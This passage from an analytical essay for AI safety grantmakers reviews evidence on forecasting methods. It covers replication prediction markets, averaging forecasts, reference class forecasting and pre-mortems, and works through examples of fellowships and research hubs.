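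Of the 12 highest-priced studies, 10 replicated (83%), compared with 4 of the 12 lowest-priced (33%). Neither of the two randomly chosen studies replicated. A funder who wanted studies that replicate would have done much better picking from the top of the list than from the bottom. The groups are small, though, and the true rate for the top group could be as low as 52%.

The two random studies were included to give traders a reason to bet carefully on the middle of the list. If a study had no chance of selection, nobody could win or lose by betting on it, so traders would ignore it and its price would mean little. The researchers also multiplied payouts to make up for the low odds of selection, so a study with a 2-in-17 chance would pay 8.5 times as much as one that was certain to be repeated.

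A funder who copied this design would have to make some grants at random. Suppose it had 41 applicants and funded the 12 with the highest prices, plus two chosen at random from the remaining 29. Bets on those 29 would need to pay 14.5 times the normal amount, and nearly all of them would be void, so betting on them would feel more like a lottery than a forecast. If the funder supported only the 12 favourites, nobody would learn whether the market was right to reject the others.

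Traders would also have a reason to cheat. No one receives a large sum when a psychology experiment is chosen for replication, but an applicant's friends could use their $50 stakes to push up the market price on a project seeking a $40,000 grant. Other traders could profit by correcting the price if enough of them were paying attention and knew the applicant.

The market's accuracy also depended on how replication was defined. Holzmeister and colleagues tried another criterion, under which a study replicates if the new effect is about as large as the original, allowing for the uncertainty in both. By that standard, only six of the 12 highest-priced studies replicated, compared with nine of the 12 lowest-priced. Small, imprecise original studies meet this criterion more easily because a wide range of new results is compatible with them. Traders had no reason to consider it, since the researchers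 paid them for forecasting a different outcome. Similarly, a market that pays out when fellows get jobs in AI safety could favour fellowships that admit people who were about to get those jobs anyway.

### Forecasting new experiments and programmes

People forecasting a replication can use at least one previous result. Funders' task is more like forecasting what a new programme will achieve, and there is less evidence about how well people do that.

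Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope's *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018) is the best-known test with academics. Online workers pressed two keys in turn for ten minutes, and the researchers motivated them in different ways, such as with different rates of pay or a donation to charity. They asked 208 academic experts to forecast how hard people would work under 15 of these schemes. The average forecast was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. Experts with more citations or a higher academic rank were no more accurate than the others.

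Averages do so well for a mathematical reason. For any set of forecasts:

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread of the forecasts

The spread is the average squared distance between each forecast and the group's mean. For example, suppose three reviewers give a project a 40%, 60% and 80% chance of success, and it succeeds. Their squared errors are 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.187. The spread is 0.027, and subtracting it from 0.187 gives 0.16, the squared error of their average forecast of 60%. The more the reviewers disagree, the more averaging helps compared with picking one of them at random, but it doesn't correct a mistake they all share.

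The key-pressing experiment was still much simpler than a training programme. It lasted minutes, and every participant did the same task. When they made their forecasts, the experts also knew how hard people had worked under three other schemes, which gave them a scale to work from.

Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville studied policymakers in international development, whose work is closer to a grantmaker's. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, they gave these policymakers the results of programme evaluations and measured how their estimates changed. The policymakers changed their estimates more after good news than after bad news, and they paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were. This suggests one reason optimism about programmes might survive experience. A funder who treats one successful fellowship as proof of concept but blames a failed one on bad luck will stay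 too optimistic even after reading many reports.

The Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament* should soon provide better evidence. It invites teams to forecast the results of randomised trials from the plans that researchers write before seeing any data. The first round opens in December 2026 with $500,000 in prizes. The contest mainly tests computational models, but it should at least show how predictable the effects of social programmes are.

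### How much carries over to field-building?

Forecasters in replication projects have unusually good information. *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* reports that 233 people without a PhD in psychology were right 59% of the time about whether 27 well-known findings would replicate, and 67% of the time when they also learned how strong the original evidence was. That information closed most of the gap between their accuracy and the experts', although the experts judged a different set of studies. Funders judging a new fellowship have no p-value to look at, and the nearest equivalent may be whether the team has done something similar before. Sempere thought this made a difference to Long-Term Future Fund grants, but nobody has measured how much.

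A replication team also follows a fixed plan, whereas a good field-building team may abandon its plan for something better. Bryce Cai, for example, dropped his introductory research projects for an internship at SecureBio. A bet that he would complete those projects would have lost, even though he ended up with a full-time job. Organisers could write a vaguer question that allowed for changes of plan, but then traders would be betting partly on how generously someone would interpret it.

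Slow results are another obstacle. Chandrashekar and colleagues ran their markets in December 2019 and September 2020 and made the payments in 2020 and 2021. A question about whether fellows are still working in AI safety after five years would tie up traders' stakes for far longer, and a $50 gift card paid five years later is unlikely to motivate anyone to read an application carefully. Funders could ask about earlier outcomes, such as how many fellows have jobs after six months, but they care less about those outcomes.

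Public forecasts could also affect the outcomes they predict. A market's price doesn't change whether a published experiment replicates. But if a market gives a new hub a 20% chance of surviving for two years, a promising director might turn down the job and other donors might stay away, making the forecast come true. A high price could give the hub an equally undeserved advantage. Funders could avoid this by keeping forecasts private, but they would lose the large, open group of traders that makes a market worth running.

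The biggest problem for prediction markets in a field as small as AI safety might be a shortage of independent traders. The people who know most about a fellowship are its staff, mentors and former fellows, and many of them can influence its results or benefit from its funding. Replication projects could exclude a handful of insiders and still have about 40 or more traders on each study. Excluding everyone with a stake in a Berkeley fellowship might leave mostly people who know little about it.

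Paying for the stakes is less of an obstacle. They came to about $8,100 for Holzmeister and colleagues' 162 traders, or roughly $200 per study, compared with an average Long-Term Future Fund grant of a little over $40,000. The traders' time would cost far more. If each spent five hours on the market, the total would be 810 hours, or about 20 hours per study.

Averaging independent judgements is the method most likely to carry over to grants, because it depends on people making different mistakes rather than on anything specific to experiments. It also takes little effort. Open Philanthropy had only one forecast per question, so a funder could improve on that by asking three or four colleagues to write down probabilities before they discuss a grant. This will help less if they have all read the same enthusiastic reference or heard the same rumours.

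A group's forecasts of failure may also deserve more trust than its forecasts of success. Traders were generally too optimistic, but when they expected a finding to fail, they were right about 90% of the time (based on only 31 findings). This fits the evidence from fellowship admissions that weak applicants are easier to identify than the very best ones, but nobody has tested whether the pattern holds for grants.

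It is harder to know how much optimism to correct for. Replication traders overestimated success by 14 percentage points on average in the pooled data, and investors in the forecasting projects that Scott Alexander and Manifold put up for sale paid over 50% more than the judges thought they were worth. But Open Philanthropy's staff gave their predictions an average probability of roughly 50%, and 51% came true. Subtracting 14 points from every forecast would have made most of the replication markets more accurate, but it would have made the markets on *Science* and *Nature* studies, which were already well judged, less accurate. A funder can find the right correction only by comparing its own past forecasts with what happened.

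## Do comparisons with similar past projects correct the planning fallacy?

People tend to expect their own projects to go faster or better than similar projects usually have, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. Checking how similar projects turned out can remove much of this optimism, but it helps less with telling good projects from bad ones. The forecast also depends heavily on which past projects the forecaster counts as similar. Most of the evidence comes from construction, student assignments and geopolitical forecasting.

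### Why people expect to finish early

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) describes two ways to forecast a project. One is to think about the project itself, including its steps, staff and possible problems. The other is to look at how similar projects turned out. Later writers usually call these the inside view and the outside view.

Kahneman and Tversky thought that people rely too much on the inside view, which makes plans too optimistic. Suppose a new fellowship has to find an office, recruit mentors, hire a manager, arrange visas and open a bank account by June. If each task has a 90% chance of being done on time, and delays are independent, the chance that all five will be done on time is only 59%. No single delay looks likely, so the organisers expect to open on time. Adding some slack often isn't enough, because people stay too close to their first estimate.

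*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells the story of a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and their guesses ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. He recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He also thought his own team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway, finished eight years later, and produced a curriculum that schools rarely used.

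In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross measured the bias in 37 psychology students who were finishing their honours theses. They asked each student for three completion dates: a best guess, one if everything went as well as possible, and one if everything went as badly as possible.

| | Average number of days | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | 27.4 | 11% |
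| Best guess | 33.9 | 30% |
| Worst case | 48.6 | 49% |
| Actual time | 55.5 | |

On average, students took longer than their own worst-case estimates. These averages understate the delay because they leave out four students who still hadn't finished when the researchers stopped checking two semesters later.

Students who expected to take longer still usually did, and the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77. Adding about 22 days to every guess would have removed the average error without changing the order in which the students were expected to finish.

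People often don't learn from earlier delays because they overlook them or treat them as one-offs. In another of Buehler and colleagues' studies, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment, and only 7% of their remarks were about the past. Most could remember missing a date they had set themselves, but they tended to blame temporary problems that seemed unlikely to recur. A fellowship organiser could similarly blame last year's late start on one slow visa and plan this year's programme without allowing for other delays.

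### Are outsiders more realistic?

Being outside a project should help a funder forecast it. Buehler and colleagues asked 123 observers to predict when other students would finish a one-hour computer tutorial. The students had expected to finish in 5.5 days on average and took 6.8, while the observers predicted 8.5. The observers were also much more likely than the students to mention how long earlier work had taken.

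*Planning Fallacy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes experienced outsiders as often "much more accurate" than the people doing the work, and recommends asking one of them how long similar projects took. Buehler and colleagues' observers were less optimistic than the students doing the work, but not more accurate. The observers were wrong by 2.7 days on average, compared with 1.8 for the students, though chance could explain that difference. The observers were also students, so the result doesn't rule out that experienced outsiders would do better.

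Open Philanthropy's investigators weren't noticeably optimistic on average either. Applicants are known to be optimistic, but a funder's staff may have already corrected for that in their own forecasts, so the funder should be careful about lowering those forecasts for the same reason.

### Honest optimism or deliberate exaggeration?

Students finishing a thesis have little reason to mislead a researcher about the date, but grant applicants are competing for money. Flyvbjerg found that rail projects cost 44.7% more than forecast on average, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more. New railways carried about half as many passengers as forecast. He argued that if poor data and models were the cause, the errors would have gone in both directions and forecasters would have improved over the 70 years covered by his cost data. Because costs kept exceeding forecasts, he instead blamed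 sincere optimism and what he called strategic misrepresentation, in which planners knowingly understate costs and exaggerate benefits to win funding.

It is hard to tell from a project's results which of these causes was at work, because both make projects disappoint. Kahneman and Tversky noted that people underestimate time and costs even when they are penalized for it, which suggests that many of them are sincere. A desire to impress could also play a part. A reader's comment on *Planning fallacy*, a copy of the LessWrong essay, quotes Wikipedia on an experiment in which people who made their predictions anonymously weren't too optimistic. This evidence is third-hand, but a funder could test for the effect by asking applicants for a private forecast that wouldn't affect the funding decision.

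Funders can also be disappointed when applicants are neither optimistic nor dishonest. Applicants' estimates may be right on average, with some too high and others too low. A funder who picks the most impressive estimates will then pick many that are too high, so the funded projects will usually fall short of their estimates.

Large overruns aren't universal. Chapman found a typical cost overrun of only 2.7% in Swedish transport projects, and 93% of the road projects delivered their intended benefits. Some researchers also blame overruns more on complexity and changes of plan than on bias. A funder shouldn't assume that every field-building applicant is 40% too optimistic just because railway planners have been.

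Exaggeration is a particular problem for funders who make a fixed correction, because the correction rewards it. Suppose a funder cuts every fellowship's promised job placements by 30%. An honest applicant who expects ten placements will get credit for only seven, while an applicant who expects ten but promises 14 will get credit for about ten. Starting from the results of similar past fellowships avoids this problem, because applicants can't change those results by promising more.

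### How reference class forecasting works

Reference class forecasting is a systematic way of taking the outside view by comparing a project with a group of past projects, called the reference class. Kahneman and Tversky set out a five-step version, which a funder could use to forecast when a new AI safety hub will open. The numbers in this example are invented.

1. **Choose the class.** The funder picks ten earlier hubs in other cities.
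2. **Collect the outcomes.** Two opened on time. The others opened one, one, two, two, three, five and eight months late, and one never opened.
3. **Find the distribution.** The typical (median) delay was two months. Eight of the ten hubs opened within five months of the planned date, and one in ten failed to open at all.
4. **Place the project in it.** The funder thinks this team is unusually well organised, and its first guess is that the hub will open on time.
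5. **Adjust the guess.** The funder moves its guess towards the typical result, and moves it further if its past guesses have been unreliable.

Kahneman and Tversky gave a formula for the last step:

forecast = class average + c × (first guess − class average)

Here c is the correlation between guesses and outcomes. A funder who doesn't know the correlation can estimate it roughly from how often it correctly predicts which of two projects will do better. If it is right 70% of the time, c is about 2 × 0.7 − 1, or 0.4. The forecast for the hub, using the median as the average, is then 2 + 0.4 × (0 − 2), or 1.2 months late. A funder no better than a coin toss would have a c of zero and should forecast two months late.

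Kahneman and Tversky gave the example of a publisher who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when similar books average 4,000. If the publisher can pick the better seller of two books 80% of the time, the corrected forecast is 8,800.

The distribution is often more useful than the single best guess. A funder paying the hub's rent could budget for five extra months to cover the delay at eight hubs out of ten. It shouldn't narrow that range much just because it likes the team. A correlation of 0.4 between guesses and outcomes shrinks the range of likely results by only 8%, according to Kahneman and Tversky's formula.

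This procedure almost never forecasts an exceptional result, which may concern funders who count on a few big successes. Kahneman and Tversky argued in its defence that forecasters can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly labelling many others as exceptional. Funders can still use the distribution of past results to estimate how common big successes are. If one hub in 20 has become outstanding, a funder can start with a 5% chance for the next one, even though its best guess is that the hub will be ordinary.

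Kahneman and Tversky admitted that nobody had systematically tested the procedure. Several researchers have since done so, mostly on construction projects.

### What happened when governments used it

The UK became the first country to require reference class forecasting for major public projects in 2003, according to *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021). Under this method, officials raise a project's estimated cost based on how much similar projects went over budget. For railways, *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 40% increase would give an even chance of staying within budget, and a 68% increase would reduce the risk of an overrun to 10%.

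Park found that the average overrun fell from 38% before the change to 5% afterwards. But this comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. The earlier figure came from a review of 50 large public projects of many kinds, while the later one covers 39 transport projects, 35 of them roads. Roads had smaller overruns than railways or bridges in Flyvbjerg's data. Park also had to leave out projects that the government cancelled, which may have been among the worst.

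A better comparison is with 68 large American transport projects from the same period whose planners didn't use the method. These projects went over budget by 7.7% on average, so small overruns were possible without it. But the American budgets included more spare money, because officials wanted a 70% chance of staying within budget, compared with 50% in Britain. When Park adjusted the British budgets to the American standard, the British projects came in 4.7% under budget on average. The gap of about 12 percentage points is much smaller than the fall from 38% to 5%, but still unlikely to be due to chance.

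About 62% of British projects stayed within budget, more than the intended 50%. In the United States, 53% did, less than the intended 70%.

Even a real fall in overruns doesn't mean that projects became cheaper. A railway that costs £138 million on a £100 million budget is 38% over. If officials had set the budget at £131 million, the same railway would have been only 5% over. The larger budget still helps the government know what it is committing to, but a generous allowance can also encourage people to spend it.

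Extra time can have the same effect. Buehler and colleagues gave some students one week to complete the one-hour tutorial and others two weeks. The first group finished after 4.3 days on average and the second after 9.1. If a funder adds three months to every hub's schedule, the hubs might open three months later.

### How it compares with other methods

*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared reference class forecasting with two standard ways to forecast costs and completion times. Monte Carlo simulation models a project many times with different random delays and costs, and earned value management extrapolates from the progress and spending so far. Reference class forecasting did best for both cost and time.

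According to Cantarelli and colleagues, however, that test used only one construction project. Batselier and Vanhoucke tried four reference classes for that project, ranging from construction projects in general to office interior work. Reference class forecasting beat the other methods only when the past projects were similar enough.

Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 papers. Most of the results favoured comparing a project with similar past ones, especially early on, when planners know few details. In a study of 420 Turkish public buildings, this method gave the most accurate forecasts before the design was ready, but other statistical methods did better afterwards. This is encouraging for funders, who usually decide before a project starts.

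One exception was an Icelandic study that found no clear reason to adopt the method because existing forecasts were already good. Another was *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* (Themsen, 2019), which followed the budgeting of a large Danish public project and concluded that attempts to remove bias from the estimates were futile. Cantarelli and colleagues also cite a 2017 review that found no rigorous tests of the method outside engineering.

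The best evidence from outside engineering comes from forecasting tournaments, though these tested several lessons together. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, randomly assigned some participants in the Good Judgment Project to a training module that took less than an hour. It taught them to look for comparison classes and base rates, update on new evidence, average different estimates and avoid common biases. Over four years of geopolitical questions, the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6–11% better than the control group's.

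An equal improvement would take Open Philanthropy's score from 0.217 to about 0.19–0.20. That would be well worth an hour's training, but grantmakers might not benefit as much. Tournament forecasters answered dozens of questions a year and could see their scores, while a grantmaker may wait years for results. Chang and colleagues' overall result also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the lesson on comparison classes.

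### Less optimism doesn't mean better choices

A forecaster can stop being too optimistic on average without getting any better at judging individual projects. Buehler and colleagues showed this in an experiment with 123 students who had to complete a computer tutorial. One group predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled when they had finished similar assignments. A third group also recalled this, then worked out when they would finish if they followed their usual pattern, and described how that could happen.

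| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished on time | Average error in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 |
| Recalled past work | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 |
| Connected past work to this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 |

Remembering past work made little difference on its own. The third group were no longer too optimistic on average, but their individual predictions were about as far off as everyone else's, because overestimates of how long the work would take had replaced some of the underestimates. Thinking about the past may not be what helped them, since they had also imagined finishing later than they hoped.

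Park's British data show the same limit on a larger scale. Although the average overrun was only 5%, the standard deviation was about 40 percentage points, and individual projects ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over. The typical size of the errors depends on both the average and the spread:

typical error = √(average error² + spread²)

If the spread had also been 40 points when the average overrun was 38%, the typical error would have been about 55 points. Reducing the average overrun to 5% would have cut the typical error to about 40 points, and removing the last 5% would have made almost no difference. Forecasters could reduce the error further only by learning more about individual projects.

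Applying the same correction to similar applicants can't help a funder choose between them. The base rate still matters for other decisions, such as whether to fund hubs at all and how much money to reserve for rescuing them.

A uniform correction can lead funders to reject good projects. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 57 hydroelectric dams financed by the World Bank. Reference class forecasting would have stopped some dams that lost money, but also some that were worth building, and overall it wouldn't have improved the economic results. A funder that marks down every applicant without lowering its standard for funding could likewise reject projects worth funding.

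Comparisons with past projects can help a funder rank applicants who belong to classes with different success rates. If established organisers succeed twice as often as new ones, the funder can use that difference to choose between an established organiser and a new one. But the comparison won't help the funder choose between two new organisers who look equally good on paper.

### A worked example for a fellowship

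Suppose a team has run three introductory AI safety courses, and all three met their goals. It now wants money for its first mentored fellowship, which would pay people while they move into the field. How likely is the fellowship to succeed?

The funder could start from a success rate of 35%, the middle of Sempere's 30–40% estimate for early Long-Term Future Fund grants. Because those 23 grants are old and varied, the funder might treat them as worth only ten past projects, or 3.5 successes and 6.5 failures. Adding the team's own three successes gives:

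(3.5 + 3) / (10 + 3) = 6.5 / 13 = 50%

The team's perfect record raises the forecast only from 35% to 50%. This caution is reasonable because a team with a 35% chance of success each time would still succeed three times in a row about 4% of the time. If many teams apply, a few will have perfect records through luck.

Treating the class as worth ten projects is a judgement about how much teams differ. In this calculation, it implies that about two-thirds of teams have a long-run success rate between roughly 20% and 50%. If teams differ more than that, a team's own record is better evidence of its success rate, and the class should count for less. The forecast would be 63% if the class were treated as worth four projects and 41% if it were treated as worth 30.

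The funder should also check that the three courses are good evidence of how the fellowship will go. Running a course doesn't show that a team can recruit good mentors or look after fellows for months. If each course counts as half a project, the forecast falls to 43%. The same happens if the courses count in full but the team left two failed projects out of its application.

Changing the reference class can matter even more. The success rates for the narrower classes below are invented, because nobody has published reliable ones. Each class again counts as much as ten past projects.

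| Reference class | Success rate | Calculation | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed AI safety grants | 35% | 6.5/13 | 50% |
| All career grants | 25% | 5.5/13 | 42% |
| Organisers on at least their second project | 55% | 8.5/13 | 65% |
| Mentored fellowships | 70% | 10/13 | 77% |

The same team's estimated chance of success now ranges from 42% to 77%, depending on the reference class. A funder that requires a 60% chance would reject the team based on either of the first two classes and accept it based on either of the other two.

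The third forecast also counts some evidence twice. The team belongs in the class of experienced organisers because it has already run a project, so the funder shouldn't give it full credit for that project again. Counting only the other two courses gives 7.5/12, or 63%.

Forecasters can also easily mistake a participant success rate, such as the 78% from MATS's alumni survey, for a project success rate. Putting 78% in the table would wrongly raise the forecast to 83%.

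### Which past projects should count?

A broad class of past projects includes more examples, but many of them may have little in common with the new project. Kahneman and Tversky gave the example of forecasting a new novel's sales. A publisher could compare the novel with all novels, with books on the same topic or with the author's earlier books. They thought that books on the same topic might be the best compromise, because novels in general vary too much and the author's earlier books may be too few to show the full range of possible sales.

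Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021), in *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations*, interviewed 76 project managers to find out what makes projects similar. Cantarelli and colleagues report that the study also tested reference classes on 52 projects. Matching projects on more characteristics made forecasts more accurate but left fewer projects in each class and made the results less reliable.

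AI safety funders will quickly run into the problem that narrower classes of similar projects contain fewer cases, which makes the success rate harder to estimate. If 35 of 100 past projects succeeded, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 26% to 45%. If seven of 20 succeeded, it runs from 15% to 59%. If the class is only five fellowships in the same region, and two succeeded, it runs from 5% to 85%, which is almost no help.

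One compromise is to keep the broad class but give more weight to the projects most like the new one. A mentored fellowship might count as a full case, an introductory course as half and a YouTube channel as a tenth. Cantarelli and colleagues describe several such methods, some of which have done better than equal weighting in early tests. But the funder should set the weights before seeing how they affect the forecast, or it may choose ones that support an applicant it already likes.

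The same goes for choosing the class. Applicants have a reason to prefer a class with a high success rate, and people often believe that their project is too unusual to compare with others. A colleague who hasn't met the applicants could choose the class from a one-line description of the project. The funder could also try three or four reasonable classes. If these give similar forecasts, the choice doesn't matter much, but if the forecasts differ as widely as those in the table, the funder should be much less certain.

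Flyvbjerg argued that the outside view is most useful for projects that are new to the people running them but familiar elsewhere. The first AI safety hub in a city fits that description, because other cities already have hubs. Similar past projects are harder to find for a completely new kind of organisation. Designers of fusion power plants have the same problem, since nobody has built one, and Cantarelli and colleagues cite a proposal to compare the plants with other projects of similar novelty and complexity. A funder could likewise compare a new kind of AI safety organisation with new organisations in other young fields.

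### Missing failures and a changing field

A reference class is less useful if it leaves out failed projects. Kahneman's curriculum expert remembered the teams that gave up. If he had looked only at finished curricula, he would have learned that the work takes seven to ten years, but not that 40% of teams never finish.

Field-building failures are easy to miss because a cancelled programme may leave behind only an old web page. Suppose a funder finds 20 past hubs online and judges that nine succeeded, a rate of 45%. If another ten closed and left no record online, the true rate is 30%. A funder's own grant records are a better starting point than a web search because they include projects that nobody wrote about afterwards. They still leave out rejected applicants, some of whom may have gone ahead with other funding.

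Success rates from older projects can also mislead, because the job market in AI safety keeps changing. Using only recent projects reduces this problem but leaves fewer to compare, and it may be too early to judge the newest ones.

Kahneman and Tversky suggested starting with the present distribution and adjusting it for the expected trend. A funder might find, for example, that 60% of fellows from recent programmes got jobs within a year. If it expects the number of fellows to grow by half and the number of jobs by a fifth, and fellows fill the same share of jobs as before, only about 48% of them would get one. That estimate could easily be wrong, because both growth rates are uncertain. But writing the rates down shows why the funder expects the next fellowship to differ from earlier ones, and lets it check them when the results come in.

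## Do pre-mortems make forecasts more accurate?

Pre-mortems help people think of more ways a project could fail and make them less confident in its plan. A few experiments suggest they also improve the plan. It is much less clear that they make probabilities more accurate, because the best-known experiments with people measured risks, plans or confidence and didn't score probabilities against outcomes. The closest test used AI models and found no clear improvement.

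In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a project has already failed and write down why. They focus on how that project might fail rather than on the base rate, which is how often similar projects fail.

### A pre-mortem for a new research hub

Klein argued in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) that projects often fail because people who know about a weakness are reluctant to mention it during planning. If the leader starts by telling the team to assume the project has failed, people can explain why without seeming disloyal.

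Suppose a funder is considering an invented grant of $400,000 over two years for an AI safety research hub in a city with few senior researchers. The founders plan to host ten people, most of them early in their careers. Following Klein's procedure, the funder would take these steps:

1. The grant investigator explains the plan to everyone taking part, including the budget, the founders' experience and the opening date.
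2. The leader announces that it is now January 2029 and the hub has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone silently writes down every reason they can think of, especially the ones they would normally be too polite to raise.
4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the investigator, and they keep going round until they have recorded them all.
5. The investigator goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

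In one of Klein's examples, nobody mentioned a deadline during a team's 90-minute kickoff meeting. During the pre-mortem, a senior executive attributed the project's imagined failure to having too little time to prepare a business case before a company review. The project manager then changed the schedule. Someone at the hub's pre-mortem might similarly know that the founders' only senior contact in the city is about to move abroad.

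Contractors at American nuclear sites have used a longer version for years. *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), by EFCOG, a group of these contractors, describes a session of about three hours, including up to 20 minutes of silent writing. The organisers can invite a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project. For the hub, that could be someone who has run a similar hub elsewhere. The funder might also hold separate sessions for its own staff and for the founders, because founders have a reason to hide their worst doubts from the people deciding on their grant.

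### From imagined causes to forecasts

Klein's procedure produces a stronger plan but no forecast. To get a forecast, the funder has to turn the imagined causes of failure into questions with a date and a checkable answer.

| Imagined cause of failure | Question to forecast | Possible change to the grant |
|---|---|---|
| No senior researcher came, so nobody could supervise the others | Will someone who has led at least two AI safety papers work from the hub three days a week by 30 September 2027? | Pay for visiting mentors |
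| The best people left for London or Berkeley | Will at least seven of the first ten residents still be there on 30 June 2028? | Offer longer stipends |
| The founding director burned out | Will the director still work there full-time on 31 December 2027? | Pay for a deputy |
| No other funder joined in | Will another funder have committed at least $100,000 by 30 June 2028? | Agree on renewal terms early |
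| Established researchers never took the hub seriously | Will at least three of five researchers named in advance give a talk there by 31 March 2028? | Find a respected adviser first |

The last question measures its cause only roughly, since a researcher might give a talk as a favour and still think little of the hub. But it is better than waiting until 2029, when everyone knows how things turned out, to ask whether people took the hub seriously.

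A cause affects the overall forecast through two things: how likely it is, and how much damage it would do.

chance of success = (chance the problem occurs × chance of success if it does) + (chance it doesn't occur × chance of success if it doesn't)

Suppose the investigator first gave the hub a 60% chance of still hosting at least eight AI safety researchers at the end of 2028, taking for granted that it would attract a senior researcher. After the pre-mortem, she puts the chance of attracting one at only 50%. She thinks the hub would have a 60% chance of success with a senior researcher and a 20% chance without one, so her forecast should fall to 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 40%.

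If the funder then pays for visiting mentors, the chance of success without a resident senior researcher might rise from 20% to 40%, which would raise the overall forecast from 40% to 50%. The investigator has to record which version of the plan each forecast is for. If the hub succeeds with the mentors, that doesn't prove her overall forecast for the original plan was too low.

She also shouldn't add up the probabilities of all the causes, because they overlap. For example, people are more likely to leave for London if no senior researcher comes. The length of the list is also poor evidence that the hub will fail, because the leader told everyone to assume failure, and a bright team could list many reasons why almost any grant failed.

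The funder has to choose which of the dozens of causes to forecast. EFCOG suggests giving each person three sticky notes to put on the risks that worry them most. But it may be hard to tell in advance which questions will matter. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to predict which factual questions their own forecasts would disagree about, then produced many forecasts of the same event to see where they differed. Across 59 college basketball games and 15 events from Metaculus, the predicted questions matched the actual disagreements less often than a random shuffle would have. A pre-mortem was one of the 11 prompts the researchers used for the Metaculus events.

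That test measured what moved the models' forecasts, which may not be what decided the events, and people may understand their own reasoning better than these models did. Still, it is a reason to write questions for four or five causes rather than just the one that seemed most important in the meeting.

### Where the 30% figure comes from

Articles about pre-mortems often cite an impressive figure for their benefits. Klein, for example, wrote that imagining that an outcome has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%. He credited research published in 1989 by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington.

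Collins, in *The premortem*, compares Klein's sentence with the original paper by Mitchell and her colleagues and finds that the paper claimed less. People gave about 30% more reasons for an outcome when they imagined it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. Mitchell and her colleagues didn't assess whether the reasons were any good, so their results don't support Klein's word "correctly".

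Someone who would normally think of ten ways for the hub to fail might therefore think of 13. The extra three could include the actual cause of failure, or they could be unlikely events, such as a flood or a lawsuit, and repeats of reasons already listed, such as the founders' inexperience.

In the 1989 experiments, whether people thought of the outcome as certain mattered more than whether they placed it in the past or the future. So the leader's flat statement that the hub has failed probably matters more than asking everyone to picture January 2029.

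Later papers repeat the 30% figure with small changes. EFCOG's paper gives it as an increase of "up to 30%" in the ability to identify risks. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) applies the 30% to machine-learning projects, citing both Klein and the 1989 paper. The original experiments counted reasons and did not test forecasts, though a funder could easily take these sentences to mean that pre-mortems improve forecasts.

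### More risks, and perhaps better plans

Later experiments did measure quality. Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016), in *How to catch a black swan*, compared pre-mortems with brainstorming among 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. They randomly assigned people to teams of four to six and trained each team in one of the two methods. All the teams then reviewed the same plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. They had 45 minutes to find risks and recommend changes.

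A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. They counted a risk as good only if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. According to Collins, the pre-mortem teams found significantly more good risks and suggested better changes to the plan.

The researchers based the torpedo plan on a real case in which the planners missed serious problems. The pre-mortem teams were better at spotting those problems too. This is stronger evidence than a high score from a panel, because the problems really happened. But it comes from one case, and 101 people in teams of that size make only 17 to 25 teams. Engineers can also use physics to judge a fuse, whereas a hub's worst problems are more likely to involve people leaving or falling out.

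*Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (Dickinson, 2018) describes a similar advantage among 111 auditors from one of the four biggest accounting firms. In an experiment by Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa, those who did a pre-mortem came up with more fraud risks, and better ones, than those who brainstormed.

Brainstorming may be a weak comparison, however. Two laboratory experiments at Michigan Technological University compared pre-mortems with imagining the worst case, which also makes people think about failure. In one, with 72 people, the two methods did not differ significantly in the number of solutions or reasons for failure people gave. In the other, 82 people evaluated a more complicated and unfamiliar plan, and those who did pre-mortems gave more reasons. A funder who already asks "What's the worst that could happen?" may therefore gain less from switching to pre-mortems than one whose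 staff only brainstorm.

EFCOG's records come from real projects but have no comparison group. At the Savannah River nuclear site, teams identified 1,232 risks in 39 pre-mortems, an average of 32 each. Of 425 risks that ended up on projects' official lists, 74% had come from pre-mortems and the rest from later reviews. That comparison favours pre-mortems because they came first, so later reviews could add only the less obvious risks that remained. Most of the risks that EFCOG graded were moderate or low, and its paper doesn't report how many of the predicted problems occurred.

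Only a few experiments have tested whether pre-mortems make plans work better in practice. *Premortem light* (2016) reports on 48 trainee army officers who tackled six unfamiliar field challenges in small teams. Each team did a short pre-mortem before half the challenges and used its normal method before the others. With the pre-mortem, teams made better plans and fewer errors and were less likely to get stuck on one idea, and the course took no longer overall.

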